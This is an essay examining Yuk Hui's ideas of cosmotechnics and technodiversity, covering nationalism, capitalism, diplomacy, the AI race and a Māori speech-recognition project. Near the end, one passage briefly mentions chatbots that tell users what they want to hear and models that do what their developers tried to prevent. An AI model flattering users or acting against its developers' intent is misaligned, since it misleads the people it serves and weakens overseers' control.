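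Hui separates himself from Dugin more clearly by what he says about tradition. He told Lovink that we must "desubstantialize" it, meaning that we should use it without treating it as a thing that a people owns. In the past century, treating tradition as a substance led mainly to nationalism, which divides an authentic self from everybody else, and to the culture industry. Hui's example of the latter was the "creative towns" that China was building to make money from its heritage. This is also why he analyses the relation between Qi and Dao instead of a particular Chinese machine. A nation can put a machine in a museum and take pride in it, which is harder to do with a relation. A government could still praise the unity of Qi and Dao as a national achievement.

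Hui used the term "metaphysical fascism" for the longing for home that he found in Heidegger, the Kyoto School and Dugin. Three years later, he told Dunker that Dugin had misread Heidegger, who wanted to transform modern technology rather than resist it. Even if Dugin did misread Heidegger, his misreading can still win followers. Hui more or less conceded this when he told Kuchinov that Heidegger's dream had become National Socialism and that the Eurasian project could also become extreme nationalism.

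*Post-Europe* is Hui's fullest answer to this longing. Heidegger held that *Heimatlosigkeit*, or homelessness, was becoming the world's destiny. Hui agrees, but he starts from that condition because he thinks a return to the *Heimat*, or homeland, is impossible. He discusses the Kyoto School philosopher Nishitani Keiji, who found a bond between body, land and homeland in the taste of Japanese rice. The example shows how innocent the feeling can be, but Nishitani was also involved in the project of overcoming modernity. In a review of the book for *International Affairs*, Staiger (2025) credits Hui with drawing on the Kyoto School without idealizing cultural purity.

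alextglee finds homelessness persuasive as a starting point but complains that it covers very different lives. A refugee and a cosmopolitan philosopher are not homeless in the same way, and Hui says too little about who makes people homeless. This matters for nationalism as well. Nationalist parties recruit people who feel that they have lost their home, by promising to give it back. Hui can tell these voters that the promise is false, but he offers them little in exchange except a better way of thinking about the loss.

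### Who might use the concept

In 2020 Hui told Kuchinov that people could misinterpret technodiversity as "a nationalist project or a technological tribalism", and that this would be a nightmare. In the same year he reminded Dunker that the people who cared about the local were Marine Le Pen, Alternative für Deutschland and Dugin. He nevertheless recommended rereading Johann Gottfried Herder, the eighteenth-century thinker who wrote about the spirit of each people. Hui calls Herder the origin of German nationalism, but recommended him because he was also an early cosmopolitan, for whom the local need not exclude anyone. This is a fair reading of Herder, but it isn't reassuring, because his cosmopolitanism didn't stop later nationalists from using the rest of his work.

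There seems to be no documented case of a nationalist or government writer building an argument on cosmotechnics by name, even though Hui's books are available in the countries where one might expect it. According to his website, Digital Milieu, the Moscow publisher Ad Marginem has brought out an anthology of his work, and Guangxi Normal University Press has published *Post-Europe* in Chinese. The clearest political use comes from the far left. In *Sketch of a Communist Political Doctrine*, the preface to the French edition of Hui's 2016 book, Junius Frey takes cosmotechnics to imply the end of capitalism as a technological system. Frey, a former member of the French collective Tiqqun, writes that Hui doesn't work for any party but does work "for us".

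Mikhailovsky and Seredkina (2025) make a related case in *Political Philosophy of Technology and Responsible Innovation in a Multipolar World*, published in a journal of the Higher School of Economics, a state university in Moscow. They argue that Western rules for responsible innovation depend on liberal ideas about the individual, and they defend ethical models for Russia and China, including a Russian "sovereign AI", that rest on other values. They describe Chinese technology as embedded in a "moral-bureaucratic cosmology" and say that in China, scholars and experts speak for the people, as the Confucian literati once did, in place of public debate. They start from Carl Mitcham's work, so the article is better evidence of a parallel argument than of a borrowing from Hui.

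The parallel is close enough to show how a government could use such an argument to excuse excluding the public. Mikhailovsky and Seredkina acknowledge that Russian society takes practically no part in decisions about science and technology. If public participation is a Western value, a government can call its absence a cultural difference rather than a fault. Mikhailovsky and Seredkina deny that technological sovereignty has to be nationalistic, and present their framework as a basis for global cooperation.

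Hui has a good reply to this. A language model trained to prefer harmony is the same kind of machine as one trained to prefer candour. On his account, labelling it as a national technology doesn't create technodiversity. Similarly, he told Lovink that a coalition of Asia, Africa and Latin America, modelled on the anti-colonial Bandung Conference of 1955, would be important but would only redistribute power unless its members reinvented their own cosmotechnics.

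He also told Kuchinov that anyone who thinks from a nation-state's standpoint will readily refuse technodiversity, because states seem able to keep their sovereignty only through military competition. He is probably right that they would refuse technodiversity itself, though they may still like its vocabulary, which commits them to very little. Hui's alternative is planetary thinking, political thought that goes beyond competing nation-states while keeping local differences. But *Yuk Hui, ‘Machine and Sovereignty’*, in Theory, Culture & Society, finds that problems of sovereignty persist in his approach, and Staiger notes that *Post-Europe* avoids examining in detail the European Union, the most developed attempt so far to pool the sovereignty of nation-states.

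The Chinese idea of *tianxia*, "all under heaven", is the hardest test of whether cosmotechnics serves nationalism, because the Chinese government already uses it. The philosopher Zhao Tingyang offers it as a model for a world order that excludes nobody. Frey regards it as the code name for an imperial project, and quotes a Chinese government document that traces the country's foreign aid and cooperation to the "Great Harmony" of all under heaven. When Dunker asked about Zhao's proposal, Hui answered that *tianxia* had been a cosmotechnics of government, in which the emperor ruled as the son of Heaven. He said it can't work now because China has satellites in the sky and nobody believes in that Heaven any more.

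This is a strong argument against taking *tianxia* at face value, though officials can keep using the phrase without holding the belief behind it. It is also a problem for Hui, because Dao belonged to the same lost cosmos. He told Dunker that Qi and Dao need not be mystical and can serve as a framework for thinking about how we relate to the nonhuman. If that is enough to make Dao usable again, Zhao can make the same argument for *tianxia*.

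## Whether technodiversity is possible under global capitalism and AI competition

A government that wanted new kinds of technology, not just existing kinds with a national label, would need some idea of what to build, and Hui offers few examples. Norton complained that *Art and Cosmotechnics* had too few, and the one he supplied, the web-standards workshop on family trees, comes from Hui's first book, *On the Existence of Digital Objects* (2016).

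The workshop does show how a technical standard can impose one people's categories on another. Chinese has separate words for a father's elder brother, a father's younger brother and a mother's brother, while English uses "uncle" for all three. If a standard offers only "uncle", every program that follows it loses the distinction.

But the committee can easily fix this by adding some categories, and Chinese and European programs will then run on the same web, through the same companies' servers. The result is one technology that accommodates more people, whereas Hui wants several technologies. The example also leaves out the companies' financial interests. The World Wide Web Consortium has many large technology companies among its members, and a standard has little effect until browser makers adopt it. Adding a word for "uncle" costs them almost nothing, so a change that threatened their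 advertising income would better test whether technodiversity is possible under capitalism.

### Laws, money and alternative networks

alextglee agrees with Hui that technologies carry assumptions about nature and society, but objects that technology is also "owned, financed, patented, militarised, standardised, platformised, and governed". The essay asks what it would mean to organize AI, logistics or agriculture on Hui's principles, and which legal and economic arrangements would make that possible. Without an answer, technodiversity may remain a philosophical ideal.

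Minitel, the French computer network of the 1980s, shows how much ownership and finance matter. The state telephone company gave households free terminals, charged for online services through the telephone bill and passed part of the money to whoever ran the service. Millions of people used it to bank and book trains before the web existed. This different kind of network could exist because a public monopoly didn't need a quick profit. Explaining it doesn't require a comparison of French and American cosmology. If ownership and finance can produce technical variety by themselves, people who want more variety should probably start by changing those.

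Hui has made at least one proposal specific enough for an engineer to build. In 2013 he and the computer scientist Harry Halpin argued that Facebook treats society as a collection of individuals joined by ties, and proposed a social network whose basic unit would be a group working on a common project. However, the idea came from Simondon's account of individuation and does not draw on Chinese or any other non-European cosmology.

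Hui still favours alternative social networks, according to ovr.news' *Philosopher Yuk Hui on Tech Control* (2026), a summary of his interview with the Spanish newspaper El País. But people join a network because their friends are already on it, so a better design can fail for lack of users. Governments can intervene, as the European Union has with its Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest messaging services to let smaller ones exchange messages with their users.

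When Romero Contreras (2025), in *Técnica, individuación y mediación*, asked Hui which global rules AI would need, Hui answered that he was neither a politician nor an ethicist, and that regulation was not his concern. He wanted alternative models of AI, with new ways of using people's data, recommending content and interacting with users. He also wanted a new industrial agenda. Companies now ask how machines can replace people, he said, when they could ask how machines might give people the time and skills to pursue their own goals.

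These are sensible aims, but by setting regulation aside Hui gives up one of the few tools that could help his alternatives survive. He recognizes that he needs an economic theory, and told Romero Contreras that he was working on a "new political economy of automation", which would require rereading Adam Smith and Marx. Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Professor Yuk Hui Awarded NWO Vici Grant* reports that this work became one of three parts of a project on AI and technodiversity, for which he won 1.5 million euros from the Dutch Research Council. Hui's research now includes alextglee's question, but he has yet to answer it.

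### Marx and competition

Marx gave a reason to think that technodiversity is impossible as long as capitalism lasts. Suppose a cloth manufacturer buys a machine that halves the labour needed to make each metre of cloth. The manufacturer can now undercut every rival and still make more money. The rivals must buy the same machine or go out of business, whatever they believe about the cosmos. Competition therefore pushes firms everywhere towards the same techniques.

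Food delivery is a current example. According to ovr.news, the estimated time for a delivery within three kilometres shrinks every year, as algorithms check riders' routes and performance more closely. A cooperative could write software that gave its riders more time, but it would then have to charge more or deliver later, and many customers would leave.

Hui's main answer to Marxists is that they treat a European concept of technology as universal, a complaint he made to Lovink in 2017. He traced the mistake to Friedrich Engels's argument that labour with tools turned apes into human beings, and added that Marx might have admitted that his own theory was European. Hui still held a similar view in *Machine and Sovereignty* (2024). According to Blaustein (2026), in *Máquina y Soberanía*, Hui argues there that nobody can resolve the present crisis by attending only to capitalism, as Marxists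 have done, or by neglecting technics, as postcolonial thinkers have.

There is good evidence for Hui's complaint. In 1929 the Soviet government contracted with Ford for help building a car factory, assuming that an American assembly line would serve socialism once workers owned it. Marx had thought along similar lines. In drafts of an 1881 letter to the Russian revolutionary Vera Zasulich, he limited his account of how capitalism arose to Western Europe, which bears out Hui's guess. But he also suggested that Russia's village communes could take over the machinery capitalism had developed without going through capitalism themselves, and he took it for granted that Europe's machines would suit every country.

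This reply doesn't answer the argument about competition, which doesn't depend on a universal concept of technology. Someone can believe that every culture once had its own cosmotechnics and still expect competition to eliminate all but the cheapest. Hui himself describes such a case in his history of the nineteenth century, when China adopted Western machines after military defeat.

### Whether the market absorbs everything

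A subtler version of the objection is that an alternative technology might succeed and become just another product. Romero Contreras asked Hui whether diversity under capitalism would soon turn into a set of market options. Hui replied that we are doomed if we start from the premise that the market can absorb everything, including its opponents. He said he met this attitude more and more among young people on the left. Although it looks critical, he called it cynical and said it was paralysing our time. He made a similar complaint later that year in an Artforum interview, which HOLO's *Yuk Hui Yearns for Substance over Spectacle in Digital Art* (2025) quotes: we are "losing our imagination and, even worse, our hope and belief".

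Hui is right that the premise can become impossible to refute. If every failed alternative is taken as proof that capitalism crushes its opponents, and every successful one as proof that it absorbs them, no evidence could count against the premise. But a discouraging belief may still be true, and Hui's two examples give his argument little support.

Hui uses Twitter to show that people can invent technologies for purposes other than Silicon Valley's. He says it came from a prototype that activists used to keep each other informed and is now a toy of Elon Musk's. The example supports his point, but it also shows a company taking over the invention. His other example is the early socialist Henri de Saint-Simon, whose followers had a different idea of industrialization and a programme for markets and transport networks. Several of those followers became leading bankers and railway promoters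 under Napoleon III and built much of the network, which served French capitalism very well.

Wikipedia would have been a better example. It has been among the world's most visited websites for many years, and it still belongs to a charity and carries no advertising. Companies have absorbed some of its value by training commercial AI models on its articles, but they haven't turned the site into a business. Wikipedia is therefore a real exception, though it survives on donations and unpaid work, and a chip factory would be difficult to fund that way.

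### Epistemological diplomacy

In *Machine and Sovereignty*, Hui looks for a political order in which states would have less reason to race each other. He begins with Hegel, who compared the state to an organism whose parts support the whole. Hegel saw no such organism above states, so in the end they settle disputes by war. Hui turns next to Carl Schmitt, the German jurist who joined the Nazi party. Schmitt expected the world to divide into a few *Großräume*, or "great spaces", each under a leading power that keeps outsiders away. Hui likes this plurality but rejects the hostility on which Schmitt based it. He also thinks digital platforms have outgrown both the state and the great space.

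His alternative is "epistemological diplomacy". Diplomats now bargain mostly over trade and weapons, but Hui wants them to work on programmes that help different kinds of knowledge and technology develop. Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Yuk Hui publishes new book 'Machine and Sovereignty'* notes that he connects three kinds of diversity: biodiversity, technodiversity and "noodiversity", or diversity of thought. Farming shows how the three can depend on each other. Farmers who grow many varieties of maize need to know how each one behaves and have tools that can handle them all. Once they buy a harvester designed for a uniform crop, they have a reason to drop the other varieties, and their children won't learn about them.

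Hui says little about who would negotiate an agreement, what it would contain or what would happen to a country that broke it. A partial precedent is UNESCO's 2005 convention on the diversity of cultural expressions, which affirms a country's right to support its own films, music and books, even where free trade would favour Hollywood. A similar treaty could protect public funding for unusual technologies. It would be harder to agree on, because choosing unusual technologies could weaken a country's defences, whereas subsidizing films does not.

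Hui puts much of his hope in recursivity, the book's central mechanism, by which a system takes in the results of its own actions and changes in response. He thinks such a system can remain open to the unexpected. Cera Tan, who reviewed the book for Theory, Culture & Society, doubts this. Drawing on the media theorist Luciana Parisi, Tan argues that the system can just as well turn the unexpected into input for its next cycle.

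Twitter users invented the hashtag in 2007 to group messages by subject, which the company had not planned. The company later built hashtags into the service and sold advertisers a place in its list of popular topics. The feedback worked, and it made Twitter better at what it already did. Hui does distinguish open systems from closed ones, which try to predict and pre-empt whatever people do. But Tan seems right that Hui gives no definite account of what would keep an open system from closing.

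Tan also criticizes Hui's use of an idea from the Japanese philosopher Kōjin Karatani, who imagines states giving their military sovereignty to the United Nations as a gift. Hui considers whether science and technology could be a gift of this kind. Following Jacques Derrida, Tan replies that a gift stops being one as soon as the giver gets something back. If states hand over their armies and receive security, they have made a trade, so Hui's proposal remains within the economy he wanted to leave.

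This objection is weaker, because hardly anything counts as a gift by Derrida's standard, and a treaty that exchanged armies for security would be well worth having even if it were not a gift. The practical difficulty is that each state would want the others to give up their armies first. Hui also adopts Kant's idea that trade keeps states cooperative because those that behave badly lose their trading partners. This fits poorly with his argument elsewhere that the conquest of markets went together with the conquest of land.

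### The race over AI

The reluctance to go first is strongest in AI. In a July 2026 interview summarized by Erasmus University Rotterdam, Hui recalled that in 2017 Silicon Valley and China both stepped up their ambitions, and Putin said that whoever controls AI will control the world. Hui compared this to a 1914 speech in which the French philosopher Henri Bergson described Germany's change from a land of poetry into a land of machines. Bergson thought the country's inner maturity had not kept up with its power, and that this had led to war. Hui had already told Lovink in 2017 that, with competition over the technological singularity about to intensify, "a war has never been so imminent".

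In the same conversation, Lovink asked whether there could be Chinese technology without Chinese thought, and Hui answered that this is what we have now. This was a large concession, because it means a country can become a technological power without first recovering its own cosmology. Hui can reconcile it with his theory by saying that Chinese engineers work within a European cosmology that came with the machines. But then the theory gives China's leaders no practical reason to change course, since the borrowed cosmology works well for them.

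AI has borne out Hui's diagnosis. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a language model that rivalled the best American ones at reasoning, although Lovink had thought in 2017 that China would probably remain a maker of hardware. R1 was a transformer, the design that Google researchers had published in 2017, and DeepSeek trained it much as American companies trained theirs, first to predict text and then with reinforcement learning. There were differences. American export controls limited the chips that DeepSeek could buy, so its engineers found ways to use less computing power, and Chinese rules require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values". But scarce chips and government rules explain these differences without reference to Dao. Leroi-Gourhan would have called them technical facts, like the spokes of a wheel.

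DeepSeek also let anyone download and use R1 for free. This is close to the gift of technology that Hui considers in *Machine and Sovereignty*, and it spread the same kind of machine further.

Hui told Romero Contreras that AI companies around the world compete over the quantity of data, efficiency and speed of calculation. He doubts that more data will make machines more knowing. In the 2026 interview he cited Jorge Luis Borges's story of Funes, who remembers everything and therefore cannot generalize. If Hui were right, a small country could ignore the race for scale and lose little. But the comparison is poor. A language model is far smaller than the text it learns from and can't store most of it, so it has to learn general patterns. Models have kept improving as companies have used more data and computing power. This is bad for technodiversity because it favours whoever can afford the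 largest machines.

A better argument for variety comes from a story Hui told Romero Contreras about the 2008 financial crisis. Alan Greenspan, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, explained that the industry's machines had only about twenty years of data. Hui commented that with a hundred years of data, we would regret having only a hundred. If every bank relies on similar models, they will all be wrong at the same time. The same goes for hospitals and armies that rely on similar AI, so a government has a selfish reason to pay for systems that work differently, and might even accept slightly worse ones as insurance. Engineers could build these without consulting any cosmology, but traditions that Silicon Valley has ignored would be a reasonable place to look for ideas.

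Hui also says the usual debate about alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, is about the wrong question. He says that norms differ between cultures and even within one country, and that a machine can't have moral autonomy in Kant's sense because it always follows rules somebody else imposed. He concludes that people must not leave judgement to weapons that select targets or to chatbots that tell users what they want to hear.

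The point about norms is fair, and it raises the question of whose values a global product should follow. But much alignment research deals with a more basic problem. Developers train models on examples and rewards instead of writing out their rules, and the models sometimes do what their developers tried to prevent. A machine that reliably followed imposed rules would be a great improvement, whether or not it counted as moral in Kant's sense. Chinese and American developers share this problem and would benefit from common tests and limits. Technodiversity would then need some agreement on safety that applied to every kind of machine.

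### A Māori test case

Tan lists Asian and Indigenous language models among the things at stake in questions of technology and sovereignty. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, built one of the best-known Indigenous systems, which turns spoken Māori into text. It asked Māori speakers to record themselves reading sentences aloud, and they contributed hundreds of hours of speech. Te Hiku used these recordings to train a familiar kind of system with tools that companies elsewhere had developed.

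Te Hiku's terms of use were much less familiar. It regards itself as looking after the recordings for the community, not owning them outright. It wrote a licence based on *kaitiakitanga*, the Māori principle of guardianship. The licence allows uses that benefit Māori and keeps the data from companies that would sell the language back to its speakers. *Kaitiakitanga* also covers people's duties towards land and water, so the project comes close to Hui's definition of cosmotechnics, because it brings both a moral and a cosmic order into technical work. It is an alternative model of AI by the standard Hui gave Romero Contreras in 2025, which includes new ways of using people's data, but probably not by the stricter standard of his 2016 book, which requires cosmology to affect what people build.

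Te Hiku also had advantages that a rival to the largest AI companies would lack: government research money, a community that wanted its language to survive, and, for some years, little commercial competition. In 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech system that was trained on recordings from the web and could also transcribe Māori. People at Te Hiku protested that OpenAI had not asked Māori for permission. Te Hiku's licence protected the recordings it held, but could not stop a company from training on recordings it found elsewhere.
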